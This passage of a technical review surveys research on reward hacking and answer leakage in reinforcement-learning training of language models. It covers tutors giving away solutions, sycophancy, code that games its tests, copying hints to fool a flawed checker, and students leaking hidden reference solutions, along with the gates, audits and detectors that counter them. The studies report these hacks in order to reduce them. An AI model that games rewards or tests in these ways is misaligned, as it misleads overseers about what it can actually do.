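| Penalty of 1.5 | 5.4% | 21.2 |
| Hard gate | 5.3% | 12.6 |

Without a defence, training roughly tripled the rate of leaks. Even the smallest penalty removed that increase, and the largest worked as well as the hard gate. One would expect this from a reward with a known maximum, in this case a success rate of 1.

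The two rules still differ when the judges reject all eight conversations about a problem. The hard gate gives every conversation −1, so the tutor learns nothing from them. With a penalty, training still reinforces the conversations that led to the best student results, which may be the ones that leaked the answer most plainly. If this happened often, the penalty should have produced more leaks than the gate, but a penalty of 1.5 didn't.

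The student seems to gain much less with the hard gate (12.6 points) than with the largest penalty (21.2 points). However, the order reversed when the tutor could plan its replies in hidden text. The gain was 20.5 points with the hard gate and 17.0 with the penalty, and the leak rates were again close, at 6.9% and 7.4%. The leak rate also jumped from 10.6% to 18.4% when the penalty rose from 0.75 to 1, which is too large a change to be explained by the choice of 500 problems. Training runs evidently vary a good deal, so the table isn't enough to tell which rule is better for the student.

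Macina and colleagues found that their tutor with 4 billion parameters gave away the solution in 61% of conversations without gates (95% confidence interval 57–65%) and in 31% with them (27–35%). The gates give a fixed reward of −0.2 whenever the tutor gives away the solution or makes a factual error. Each percentage covers 494 problems.

The increase is large, but it can't be attributed to removing the leak gate alone, because the experiment removed both gates together. The gate for factual errors also forbids the tutor to dictate words for the student to repeat. During development, tutors had told the student the answer and asked the student to repeat it, which put the answer in the student's own messages, where the test doesn't hide it. The comparison also uses only one training run per version.

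Another version kept both gates but tested the student on the original problem instead of a new one, still with the tutor's words hidden. This tutor handed over the solution in 47% of conversations. The gates therefore worked better when leaking did less to raise the tutor's reward. This supports using the two remedies together, because an imperfect judge then has fewer leaks to catch.

Leaks didn't always fall during training with the gates. A larger tutor, with 27 billion parameters, gave away the solution in 9% of conversations both before and after training, while one with 14 billion parameters went from 98% to 32%. Macina and colleagues removed the gates only from the smallest tutor, so it is still unknown how much leaking a gate prevents in a model that rarely leaked before training.

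The rates from the two tutoring studies can't be compared. Both tested the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on problems from the same collection, but Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found leaks in 29.3% of its conversations and Macina and colleagues in 92.9%. The studies used different judges, and the later one has a strict standard for what counts as giving help away. Its training rules reject a tutor that names the key method before the student has tried anything, even as a question such as "what do you get when you factor out x?" How a study sets up and judges the conversations can evidently change the rate by more than most defences do.

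### How severe a soft gate should be

A gate can be soft in form and still remove nearly all the reward from a hack. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, built a gate with adjustable severity. They worked with a reward model, which scores responses by predicting human preferences. One language model, the Hacker, learned to write responses that the reward model overrated. A small classifier, the Auditor, learned to recognise those responses from the reward model's internal activity. The researchers then froze the Auditor and trained an ordinary model with the reward:

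gated reward = original reward × A^γ

The gate multiplies a response's reward by A^γ, where A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine and γ sets the severity. With γ at 0 there is no gate. With γ at 2, a response with A = 0.9 keeps 81% of its reward, and one with A = 0.2 keeps 4%. Raising γ brings the gate closer to a hard one, but it also reduces the reward for the response with A = 0.9, to 59% of the original when γ is 5 and 35% when γ is 10.

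None of the hacks in this study is a leaked answer. The researchers looked at sycophancy, where a model abandons a correct answer because the user disagrees, at needlessly long summaries, and at code that games its tests. The closest to copying is a program that contains the expected outputs instead of computing them. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Measure | Sycophancy | Length | Code gaming |
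| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 tokens | 3.8% |
| Trained without the gate | 67.6% | 341 tokens | 56.9% |
| Trained without the gate but kept close to the starting model | 53.8% | 261 tokens | 43.7% |
| Trained with the gate | 36.4% | 157 tokens | 18.4% |
| Best severity, γ | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Reward kept by genuine responses | 81.8% | 78.8% | 80.5% |
| Reward kept by exploits | 6.1% | 5.4% | 7.3% |

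The gated training also included a term that keeps the model close to its starting point, so the third row is the fairer comparison. Compared with that row, the gate cut code gaming by more than half, but the rate was still nearly five times what it had been before training. The share of programs that passed held-out tests at the first attempt was also higher with the gate, at 38.4% compared with 37.1% without it.

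Making the gate stricter than the best setting reduced hacking further but began to suppress good behaviour. The Auditor misclassified between 4% and 9% of responses, depending on the task and on whether the responses were genuine. It was also more confident about some genuine responses than others, and a higher γ magnifies those differences. Signs of this appeared even at the best setting. In the sycophancy task, the gate changed the ranking of genuine responses so much that the correlation between the original and gated rankings was only 0.58.

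The reward that a soft gate leaves to copied answers would matter most on hard questions. Suppose a leak gate let honest traces keep 80% of their reward and copies keep 6%. In the running example, the honest derivation would earn 0.48 and the copy 0.06. On a question so hard that an honest trace earns only 0.05 before the gate, it would earn 0.04 after it, which is still less than the copy's 0.06. A hard gate that caught the copy would reduce its reward to zero.

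In Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), replacing the document-searching model's adaptive gate with a fixed-weight one did even more harm than removing it. Verma concludes that a gate's timing matters more than the strength of the penalties, though this is a judgement about training quality, not a measurement of hacking.

### When a few hacks become many

A softened or imperfect gate still rewards some hacks. If training then makes those hacks rarer, developers can tolerate them, but if it makes them more common, a small leak rate early on says little about the finished model. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out the conditions for each case. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker sets the reward.)

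They assume that the checker accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Let p be the share of all responses that the checker accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are hacks. The share of correct responses is then p × (1 − q). Training raises p, but correctness falls if the shift towards hacks outweighs the gain in acceptance:

p × growth rate of q > (1 − q) × growth rate of p

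For example, if acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the hacked share of accepted responses rises from 10% to 20%, the correct share of all responses still grows, from 45% to 48%. If the hacked share reaches 30% instead, the correct share falls to 42%. The average reward is the same in both cases, so a developer watching only the reward would see no difference.

The next step is to find out when q grows. Let g, h and n be the average directions in which a change to the model's parameters makes correct, hacked and rejected responses more likely. Then q grows when:

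(h − g) · (g − n) + q × ‖h − g‖² > 0

The second term, *hack bias*, is never negative and grows with q, because rewarding the hacks that the model already writes makes them more likely. The first term, which Moya and colleagues call "correctness-to-hack leakage" (unrelated to leaked answers), measures whether the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses. When this term is negative, learning to answer correctly makes hacks less likely, which counteracts the hack bias.

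Consider a toy model with just three adjustable scores: one for deriving the answer, one for copying it and one for writing something the checker rejects. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so copying grows only if it already makes up more than half of the accepted responses. But copying is usually easier to learn than deriving. If its score responds twice as strongly to parameter changes, the threshold drops to 20%, and if it responds three times as strongly, to 10%. So no single leak rate is safe for every task, because copying that would die out on easy problems could take over at the same leak rate on problems where deriving the answer is hard to learn.

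Moya and colleagues saw a similar pattern in simulations of a small model choosing among fixed responses. When hacks began as 10% of accepted responses, reward and correctness both improved. With a starting share of 30%, correctness improved at first and then fell, and with 50% it fell throughout. The formula describes only the current moment, because the directions g, h and n change as the model learns, so a run can improve at first and deteriorate later.

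They also trained a real language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule. The checker was deliberately flawed and looked only at the last pair. Every prompt contained a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so a model that copied the hint earned the reward with a wrong answer. Although this involves copying, it counts as exploiting a hint and a flawed checker, because the copied text isn't the correct answer.

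The researchers first trained the model to imitate a mixture of correct, hint-copying and rejected examples. Over the next 20 rounds of GRPO, hacks rose from 56.2% to 97.8% of accepted responses. The checker's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of all responses that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five training runs showed the same pattern. However, hacks were already the majority of accepted responses before GRPO began, and a second experiment started at 61.2%. The language-model experiments therefore confirm that a large hacked share can grow, but the researchers tested a small starting share only in simulations.

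Adding correctness labels reversed the result. In these runs the researchers audited some or all of the accepted responses and adjusted each update to make the hacks they found less likely. When they audited every accepted response, hacks made up 1.7% of all responses at the end. The figure was 5.2% when they audited half and 4.4% when they audited a quarter, which took only about 72 audits per run.

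This result is encouraging for developers who can't check everything, but it depends on the audits being random. Any accepted response could be checked, so every form of the hack risked being caught. A leak gate that catches 75% of copies but always misses the disguised ones is much weaker than one might expect from these figures.

### The rates side by side

The table gives the main rates from these studies. Each row compares the rates with and without a defence under one definition of hacking, so comparisons between rows mean little. Only the two tutoring rows count solutions given away.

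| Study | Defence removed or weakened | What counted as hacking | Rate with the defence | Rate without it | Sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *H²R* | Hard correctness gate | Wrong proof with a process score of at least 3 | 0.0%, which conflicts with the average scores | 34.2% (18.7% with a soft gate) | 46 test problems |
| Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues | Hard gate for leaks and unhelpful tutoring | Tutor gives away the solution | 5.3% | 89.5% (5.4% with a penalty of 1.5) | 500 test problems |
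| Macina and colleagues | Gates for handing over the solution and for factual errors | Tutor hands over the solution | 31% | 61% | 494 test problems, one training run per version |
| Beigi and colleagues, sycophancy | Soft gate based on the Auditor | Model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees | 36.4% | 67.6% (53.8% if kept close to the starting model) | Three random seeds |
| Beigi and colleagues, code | Soft gate based on the Auditor | Program games its tests | 18.4% | 56.9% (43.7% if kept close to the starting model) | Three random seeds |
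| Moya and colleagues | Audits of accepted responses | Checker accepts a wrong answer | 1.7% (4.4% with a quarter audited) | 97.2% | 128 responses to 32 prompts in each of five runs |

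## The case for never showing the trace writer the answer, and the case against

A penalty or a gate can act only on the leaks that a detector recognises. Developers can avoid depending on a detector by keeping the reference answer away from the trace writer. A writer that never sees the answer can't copy it, however large the reward for copying, so developers don't have to tune a penalty or anticipate how a leak might be disguised. The writer may still guess the answer or recall one it has memorised, but both are harder than copying.

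Another argument for withholding the answer is that a trace written with the answer in view may be bad training material even if the writer doesn't copy it and the trace is correct and reads like a derivation. If so, checking the final answers won't make such traces safe.

### Correct traces that do harm

The best evidence for the second argument comes from Lee and colleagues, who compared traces that Qwen3-8B wrote from the question alone with traces it wrote when the prompt gave the answer and asked the model to reason towards it. They kept only the 935 problems for which both kinds of prompt produced a correct trace. Because the model learned by imitation, the experiment shows what a model learns from answer-conditioned traces, but not whether reinforcement learning leads a model to write them.

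They then trained the model on several variations of these traces:

| Traces used for training | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
| --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 95.2% |
| Answer-blind | 95.1% |
| Answer-blind, cut to the length of the answer-conditioned traces | 95.0% |
| Answer-conditioned | 78.9% |
| Answer-conditioned, only the 438 that state the answer early | 64.2% |
| The same 438, without the line that first states the answer | 88.8% |
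| Answer-conditioned, only the other 497 | 86.2% |

Training on answer-blind traces left the model's performance about the same, so almost all of the 16-point gap comes from the harm done by training on answer-conditioned traces. Those traces were about 5,800 characters shorter, but length doesn't explain the gap, because cutting the blind traces to match made no difference.

Most of the damage came from traces that stated the answer early. Lee and colleagues split the answer-conditioned traces by whether they gave the reference answer within the first fifth of the reasoning, and they call the share that did the *answer-first rate*. Training on the early group gave a score 22 points lower than training on the rest in the run shown in the table, and 13 and 18 points lower in two repeats. The two groups cover different problems, but blind traces for the same two sets of problems gave almost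 equal scores, 94.0% and 94.8%, so the choice of problems wasn't the cause.

The deletion result is the most surprising. Lee and colleagues removed only the line in which each early trace first stated the answer, typically 302 characters or 1.4% of the text. The score rose by almost 25 points, even though the model had also written the rest of the trace with the answer in view. This suggests that stating the answer early causes most of the harm by itself, whereas Lee and colleagues describe the whole trace as a rationalisation and the early answer as its symptom.

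On test questions, with no answer in the prompt, the model trained on traces whose writer had seen the answer stated its own answer early in 48.7% of its traces, compared with 36.5% for the model trained on blind traces. It wrote longer traces than the other model, although its training traces were shorter, and it never reached an answer on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4%. Of its wrong answers, 74.2% appeared early. It seems to have learned from its training traces to commit to an answer first, which works well only if the answer is already known.

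A further comparison weakens the case for *never* showing the answer. Lee and colleagues kept the answer in the prompt and changed only the instruction. When they told the model to derive the solution from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end, the traces scored 90.7%, recovering 11.8 of the 16.2 lost points. Two neutral instructions, "final-check" and "out-of-band", gave 93.7% and 94.3%. Most of the harm therefore came from asking the model to reason towards the answer, and little came from the answer's presence. Its presence may have done slightly more harm than these figures imply, because the runs with neutral instructions used a different memory-saving set-up, under which blind traces scored 96.2% in one run.

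The damage also varied widely between models and tasks. Across eight models, the loss ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points and correlated closely (0.96) with how much the answer-first rate rose when the model could see the answer. Developers can measure that rise before any training, and doing so takes little compute. The model that lost only 1.2 points, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, stated the answer early no more often when it could see the answer than when it couldn't. On programming problems, where the model saw a reference solution, the loss was about 9 points. Two multiple-choice tests showed no clear loss, perhaps because their questions need less derivation.

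### A student that cites a solution it never saw

Keeping the answer out of the writer's prompt may not be enough if the answer influences the feedback on every token, as it does in *on-policy self-distillation*. In this training method, one model acts as both student and teacher. The student sees only the question and writes a rollout. The teacher sees the question and a worked solution, and at each position in the student's rollout it produces a probability for every possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. ("On-policy" means that the student learns from text it wrote itself.) The method gives feedback on every token, where an outcome reward gives one number for the whole rollout, and it doesn't need a larger model as the teacher.

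The student in this method is never shown the answer, but Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Distilled RLVR* that it leaks anyway. One trained model, with no reference solution in its prompt, had to decide whether the mean of a sample was within $1 of the population mean. It wrote that "the reference solution uses 9 values" and assumed that the sample had nine prices. Later it wrote that the reference solution's answer was "No", which contradicted its own calculation, and re-examined its work.

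Such leaks became steadily more common over 100 training steps. Accuracy on separate questions peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell. The gap between the student's predictions and the teacher's, measured by KL divergence, dipped briefly, then stayed close to where it started. The gap shrank steadily when the teacher was instead a separate model that saw only the question.

Yang and colleagues explain the difference with *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a question about an equation has two equally common worked solutions, one by factorising and one by the quadratic formula. A teacher given the factorising solution assigns a probability of 90% to the opening word "Factorise" and 10% to "Substitute". A teacher given the other solution assigns the reverse. The student's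 input doesn't show which solution the teacher has, so its best policy is to give each word 50%.

Even this ideal student doesn't match the teacher. Its divergence from the teacher is 0.37 in both cases, and 0.37 is also the mutual information between the opening word and the solution. Yang and colleagues prove that, in general:

average divergence from the teacher = divergence from the average teacher + mutual information

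A student that gave "Factorise" a probability of 70% would have an average divergence of 0.46, of which 0.09 comes from the first term. Training can remove the 0.09 but not the remaining 0.37, because that depends only on how much the teacher's predictions change with the solution it sees.

The mutual information is a constant, so it doesn't affect the average update. But each individual update uses one particular solution. For the ideal student, a teacher with the factorising solution pushes "Factorise" up in proportion to 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4, and a teacher with the other solution pushes it down by the same amount. These pushes matter little early in training, when the student still has a lot to learn from the average teacher. Once the student is close to the average teacher, they make up almost all of each update, and they don't get smaller. Yang and colleagues argue that they accumulate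 and teach the model to associate each question with its own hidden solution.

This fits the rise and fall in accuracy, but the argument has two weaknesses. First, each training question usually comes with only one solution, so the pushes for that question all go in the same direction. Second, a large enough student could close the gap on the training questions by memorising the solutions, so Yang and colleagues' claim that no student could close it, whatever its capacity, really applies only to new questions.

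The argument also doesn't explain the example well. A teacher with a reference solution in its prompt is more likely to write "the reference solution", whatever that solution is, so a student that matched the average teacher perfectly would still learn the phrase.

Training the student on less of the teacher's probability distribution didn't solve the problem. When the student learned only from the teacher's most likely token, leaks were more frequent than with the full set of probabilities. When training adjusted only the token to which the student assigned the highest probability, leaks were rarer but still increased.

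### Letting the answer set only the size of an update

The remedy that Yang and colleagues propose leaves the direction of each update to an outcome reward and gives the teacher a say only in its size. Their method, RLSD, multiplies the GRPO advantage by a weight for each token:

token advantage = rollout advantage × [(1 − λ) + λ × weight]

In a rollout with a positive advantage, the weight is the teacher's probability for the token divided by the student's. In a rollout with a negative advantage, the ratio is inverted, so tokens that the teacher finds less likely than the student does are penalised more. The weight is never negative, so it can't turn a penalty into a reward.

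The published settings also keep the teacher's influence small. The algorithm keeps the weight between 0.8 and 1.2, and λ starts at 0.5, so the teacher can change a token's advantage by at most 10%. λ then falls to zero over the first 50 steps, after which the method is ordinary GRPO.

Yang and colleagues tested RLSD on a Qwen model that accepts images, using five reasoning benchmarks. The model averaged 51.5% before training, 52.5% after self-distillation, 53.9% after 200 steps of GRPO and 56.2% after 200 steps of RLSD. Adding the self-distillation objective to GRPO gave 52.9%, worse than GRPO alone. RLSD needed only the final answer, whereas self-distillation used full solutions from a much larger model. RLSD's 2.3-point gain over GRPO is surprisingly large for such a small and brief adjustment, so the experiment would be worth repeating with other models.

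### How much the solution adds

Whether a solution is worth these risks depends on how much it helps. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, prepared six versions of the reference for each of 5,319 mathematics problems. All six ended in the same answer, but they ranged from the bare answer, at 13 tokens, to a complete trace that averaged 4,916. The team also trained a student with a teacher that had no reference.

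That last comparison is possible because Qwen3-1.7B, their main model, has two modes. It can think at length before it answers, or it can respond directly. The teacher used the thinking mode and the student wrote direct responses, so the teacher had something to teach even without a reference. The researchers then tested the student in thinking mode:

| What the teacher saw besides the question | Gain in accuracy after 100 steps (percentage points) |
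| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1.8 |
| The answer to a different problem | 1.7 |
| The answer | 2.4 |
| A polished solution | 3.1 |
| A complete trace | 2.4 |

Most of the improvement therefore needed no reference. The polished solution added 1.3 points, but this gain was no longer statistically significant after Zhang and colleagues corrected for testing six versions. In a second model, SmolLM3-3B, a complete trace added 2 points after 50 steps, but by step 100 every version of that model was below its starting accuracy.

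The references did worse when the student also used the thinking mode during training. After 50 steps, the gains had turned into losses with all three kinds of reference tested. With both roles in the same mode, the reference is the main difference between the teacher and the student at the start, so it has the most influence in this version. However, the rollouts were also much longer and the training covered only their first 1,024 tokens, so the reference may not be the only cause. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy, not leaks.

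*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a critical review of self-distillation, describes work by Kaur and colleagues in which the method reduced the accuracy of thinking models by up to 17% in relative terms. One possible cause is that a teacher shown the answer gives low probabilities to words that express hesitation, such as "wait" and "maybe", so the student stops using them and explores fewer alternatives. Zhang and colleagues found the same low probabilities. But when they exempted those words from training, students that wrote direct responses used them about as often as before and were no more accurate, so the explanation remains uncertain.

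Robert and Qader propose that showing the teacher privileged information helps only if the student could reconstruct that information for itself when in use. In one comparison they cite, where a stronger model taught a weaker one, step-by-step hints raised the score on a general exam from 63.0 to 71.3, while the final answer alone lowered it to 59.5. In another, a critique that rewrote only the student's wrong steps beat a reference solution by 5.3 points.

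The rule is sensible but hard to apply in advance, because whether a student can reconstruct a hint depends on the student and the problem. The evidence for it is also less consistent than Robert and Qader's conclusion implies. They rank the final answer as the riskiest thing to show, yet showing it did no harm in Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, and RLSD used it successfully.

### When blind attempts all fail

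The first argument for showing the trace writer the answer is that, without it, the model learns nothing from problems it can't solve. When every rollout in a group fails, GRPO gets no training signal from the group, and a filter that keeps only correct traces discards them all. Withholding the answer is safe on these problems mainly for that reason.

Lee and colleagues' main experiment can't settle whether the trace writer should ever see the answer, because it excluded every problem the model had failed to solve without seeing it. It shows that conditioning on the answer does harm where the answer isn't needed. In a smaller test, they added answer-conditioned traces for the failed problems to traces written without the answer for the solved ones. The additions made up 45.8% of the training set and lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 from 95.2% to 91.2%. The drop matters, but a benchmark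 that the model already solves 95% of leaves little room to measure gains on harder problems.

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RAVR*, make the argument for showing the answer mathematically. They score a trace by the probability it gives the reference answer, as in a likelihood reward. Bayes' rule then gives the chance of each trace once the answer is known:

P(trace | question, answer) = P(trace | question) × score ÷ average score

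Suppose a model writes a good trace once in a hundred attempts. The good trace gives the reference answer a probability of 90%, and the others give it 1%. If a trace's score is that probability, the average score is 0.0189. The good trace contributes 0.009 of this, so knowing the answer raises the chance of writing it from 1% to about 48%. Knowing the answer can't lower the average score and normally raises it, by the variance of the scores divided by their original average.

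The proof is correct, but the formula raises the probability of a lucky guess by the same factor as that of a derivation with the same score, and a guess that opens with "The answer is 69" has a high score. The formula also describes a writer that follows Bayes' rule exactly, whereas a real model with the answer in its prompt may write quite different text.

Lin and colleagues took 50 hard questions on which Qwen3-1.7B had failed eight times in a row, gave the model the answers and asked for the reasoning. A GPT-5 judge rated more than half of the resulting traces as logically coherent, with no sign that the writer had seen the answer. Showing the model the answer can therefore produce plausible traces where its blind attempts had failed, though a judge that reads only the text may accept a well-written justification of a known answer.

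Their training method, RAVR, uses one model as both an answer-conditioned writer and a blind writer. A trace from the answer-conditioned writer earns reward for making the reference answer more probable than the blind writer's traces do on average. On its own, this would encourage copying. RAVR therefore subtracts the KL divergence between the two writers, multiplied by the same improvement:

objective = improvement − improvement × divergence

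The deduction therefore grows with the improvement that a leak brings, unlike a fixed penalty. But the divergence also pulls the blind writer towards the answer-conditioned one. Training could reduce the deduction for a leak by teaching the blind writer to state answers early as well, a habit that Lee and colleagues found so damaging.

After training on a set of general questions, the model scored 40.9% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 35.0% for GRPO and 35.4% for DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. This is a clear gain, but GPQA Diamond is one of the two multiple-choice tests on which Lee and colleagues found no harm from answer-conditioned traces, so it is poorly suited to detecting such harm. Lin and colleagues also report improvements in mathematics.

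### Training a model to reason backwards

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) provides a more direct test. Korman trained Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO until it stopped improving, then trained a second model, the inverse model, to reconstruct the first model's reasoning from the question and the answer. The inverse model learned from correct traces that the first model had written without seeing the answer, so it was trained to reproduce that reasoning rather than to justify the answer.

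At first the inverse model tended to ignore the answer, which is the opposite of leaking, and some of its traces led to wrong results. Korman added a training term that made correct traces more probable than incorrect ones for the same question. The finished inverse model wrote one trace for each new problem. Korman kept the trace if the original model, given the question and the trace but not the answer, answered correctly. Korman then trained the original model on the kept traces.

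Korman points out that this filter would pass a trace that only repeated the answer. The original model's later performance on test problems is better evidence, since it had neither the answer nor the inverse model there. The main task was Countdown, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. "Hard" problems are those the model had solved in at most a quarter of its attempts.

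| Further training on new Countdown problems | Hard problems solved in one attempt | Hard problems solved at least once in 32 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8% | 64% |
| The model's own correct traces | 13% | 75% |
| Inverse model's traces | 19% | 85% |
| Three quarters inverse traces, one quarter its own | 19% | 87% |
| More GRPO | 23% | 79% |

The model had failed all 32 blind attempts on 17% of the new problems. For 30% of those, the inverse model produced a trace that passed the filter. The test gave the trained model no answer to copy, so its improvement is good evidence that the traces taught it a method. Continued GRPO was better at solving hard problems in one attempt, though it had to generate new rollouts throughout training.

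Countdown is an unusually favourable case because the answer is a complete arithmetic expression. An answer such as "(8 − 2) × 4 + 1" shows every operation, so it is more like a worked solution than a final number. On GSM8K, where the answer is a single number, the benefit was much smaller. Training only on inverse traces raised success on hard problems from 7% to 15%, but training on the model's own correct traces raised it to 13%. Accuracy on all problems fell from 82% to 76% with the inverse traces and only to 81% with the model's own. Compared with the model's own traces, inverse traces therefore gained 2 points on hard problems but lost 5 points overall, which looks rather like a milder version of the damage that Lee and colleagues found. Using inverse traces for a quarter of the training avoided most of that loss, with 14% on hard problems and 80% overall.

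### Showing actions instead of answers

*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* offers a different kind of evidence because it never gives its models a final answer. The models had to plan trips and serve a shop's customers by calling software tools. Their privileged information came from successful attempts by a stronger model, DeepSeek V3.1, with the reasoning removed. It took one of three forms: the full tool calls, only the tools' names, or a hint that the model in training had written from the stronger model's attempt.

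The main method, π-Distill, again uses one model in two roles. The teacher receives the privileged information and earns reward for completing the task, but loses reward for actions the student would be unlikely to take. The student receives only the task and learns from the teacher's attempts. Developers can train either role or both, and because the roles share parameters, training the teacher also changes the student.

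| Training of Qwen3-8B | Trip planning | Shop service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.6% | 3.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 23.9% |
| Imitation of DeepSeek's full reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 32.3% | 29.1% |
| Self-distillation with an outcome reward | 37.5% | 27.3% |
| π-Distill, both roles | 41.1% | 30.6% |
| π-Distill, teacher only | 44.1% | 29.7% |

All these scores are for tasks outside the training set, which the models attempted without privileged information. On trip planning, the best version almost matched DeepSeek V3.1's score of 45.0%.

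The difference between a tool call and an answer probably matters here. If the privileged information shows that the stronger model looked up a customer's account, a model that copies the lookup is often doing what a competent agent should do anyway, and it still has to read the result and decide what to do next. Copying can go wrong when the call includes details the model had no legitimate way to know, as when Chen and colleagues' corrector used a customer's name that the customer had never given. The version that shows only the tools' names avoids this because the model has to find the details itself.

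### What separates the harmful traces from the useful ones

The instruction explains only part of the difference. Changing it recovered most of the lost accuracy in Lee and colleagues' experiment, and Korman's inverse model was not told to justify anything. But RAVR got good results with an instruction close to the harmful one. It asks for an explanation that leads to the reference answer "without mentioning or implying any prior access to the reference answer", and so adds a requirement to conceal that access.

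The kind of information matters too. Self-distillation with an outcome reward beat reinforcement learning by 10 points on trip planning when the teacher saw another model's actions. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a similar combination that gave the teacher full worked solutions did slightly worse than GRPO alone. The tasks and models differed, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that information is safer when it leaves most of the problem for the student to solve.

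Perhaps the most important difference is how the training judges a trace from the question alone. The more useful test is whether a blind writer, who sees only the question, could plausibly have written the trace. Checking whether the trace helps a reader who has only the question isn't enough, because a copied answer helps a great deal. RAVR and π-Distill both penalise traces that a blind writer would find improbable, as does the mismatch penalty in Reinforcement Learning Teachers. Korman's inverse model learned from traces that a blind writer had written. Lee and colleagues' answer-conditioned traces were not tested this way, and a blind writer could have produced the single line that caused most of the harm only by guessing.

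This test has a drawback on the problems for which the answer is most needed. If a model never solves a problem, a blind writer is also unlikely to produce the missing step, so a strict test will reject that step along with the leaks. The results for π-Distill suggest that this difficulty is real, since final performance tended to be worse the further the privileged information moved the teacher from the student at the start. Showing the answer may therefore work best on problems that are only slightly too hard for the model. Even on Countdown, where the inverse model was shown the whole expression, it found no usable trace for 70% of the problems that the original model had never solved.

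For problems that a model can already solve, the evidence favours traces written without the answer, since hiding it loses little and avoids the damage. For problems the model can't yet solve, a developer could show the answer with a neutral instruction and keep only traces that a writer might have produced without seeing it. A good starting point would be to repeat Lee and colleagues' test with the failed problems, using that instruction, and measure the result on problems the model couldn't already solve.

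## Which checks can recognise a leak

Developers need a test to identify traces that a writer might have produced without the answer, whether they want to keep only those traces or use gates or penalties. Some tests search the trace for the answer, which works for plain copies but misses much of what a trace can reveal. Others ignore the wording and measure the model's behaviour, usually by finding how early it could have answered. These can catch copying that leaves no mark on the text, but they also flag legitimate answers to easy questions.

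### Searching the text for the answer

The simplest test is to search the trace for the reference answer. *Reasoning that Travels* does this for AIME problems, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program splits each trace into ten roughly equal parts and finds the first part that contains the answer as a separate number, so a 69 inside 1,690 doesn't count.

A search like this can miss leaks and can flag traces that don't contain one. In the pencil problem, whose answer is 69, it would miss "sixty-nine" and "one less than 70". It would also flag a 69 that meant something else. Such false matches are a serious problem when the answer is a small number, since almost any mathematical trace contains a 2. The search would also flag every complete derivation, though searching only near the start of the trace, as Lee and colleagues did, makes this less likely.

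Matching is even less useful when the answer is a letter or a table. *Reasoning that Travels* uses a DeepSeek model as a judge for multiple-choice questions and for ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles in which the answer is a whole grid of people and their attributes. The judge receives the correct answer and the ten parts of the trace, and names the earliest part that states the complete answer. It must not solve the problem itself, infer an unstated answer, or combine pieces from separate steps. If a statement spans two parts, the later part counts.

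The researchers checked 50 of the judge's decisions on each dataset and agreed with all of them, though a judge that is wrong 5% of the time would still pass 50 such checks about 8% of the time. The rules also make the task easy, because the judge only has to find an explicit and complete statement. When the same model had to decide whether part of an AIME trace mainly offered an approach or had already begun the derivation, the researchers agreed with it in only 42 of 50 cases. Enforcing Xia and colleagues' ban on key intermediate computations requires a judgement more like this one.

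A rule that looks only for explicit answers also misses a lot of help. In one version of the experiment, a second model read part of a trace and could continue the reasoning before it answered. On AIME problems, 88.11% of its first correct answers came before the trace had stated the answer. It could have solved some of those problems alone, so the researchers separately examined 494 partial traces that had helped a model solve a problem it had failed without them. About half offered an approach, and about half contained concrete results such as a derived equation. A hint writer could pass on results like these without stating the answer.

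The same weakness is clearer in the logic puzzles. In 40.1% of the successful cases, the second model, when made to answer immediately, got the whole grid right before the trace had stated the complete answer. On average, 82.8% of the cells had appeared in the trace by the time the model first succeeded. A judge that flags only the complete answer would miss a hint that fills in four fifths of the grid.

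### Traces with the answer removed

An experiment in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) suggests that deleting the answer from a trace and keeping the rest may achieve very little. The paper is mainly about how reinforcement learning narrows the range of solutions that a model tries in Countdown, the number game that Korman also used. For one test, Zhou and Li needed to start the model on a particular solution without telling it the rest.

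One option was to give the model text from its own successful reasoning, without the final expression. On 29 problems, with 16 attempts at each, the model completed the solution in 99.8% of attempts when given this text. When given only the numbers, it succeeded in 0.2% of attempts, and adding the first operator raised this to 1.7%.

The contrast probably exaggerates how much the words revealed. At that stage of training, the model solved about 30% of a larger set of Countdown problems in a single ordinary attempt, so the bare numbers seem to have hampered it as well as leaving out information. But the reasoning in words clearly contained the plan for the solution, and screening it for particular words did not remove the plan.

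For example, the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. A trace might show that 4 × 9 is 12 too many and that the other two numbers add up to 12. The only step left is to write out the final expression, which the trace never includes.

Zhou and Li therefore used a *predictability gate*, which checks whether the rest of the solution can be predicted from the text supplied so far. The opening "4 ×" passes because it can be continued in several ways, including 4 × 7 − (9 − 5). Openings that gave only the first number and operator passed the gate on all 150 problems (median score 0), while successful reasoning failed it on all 150 (median score 1), even without the final expression. The gate tests for information rather than particular words, so a rephrased leak should still fail.

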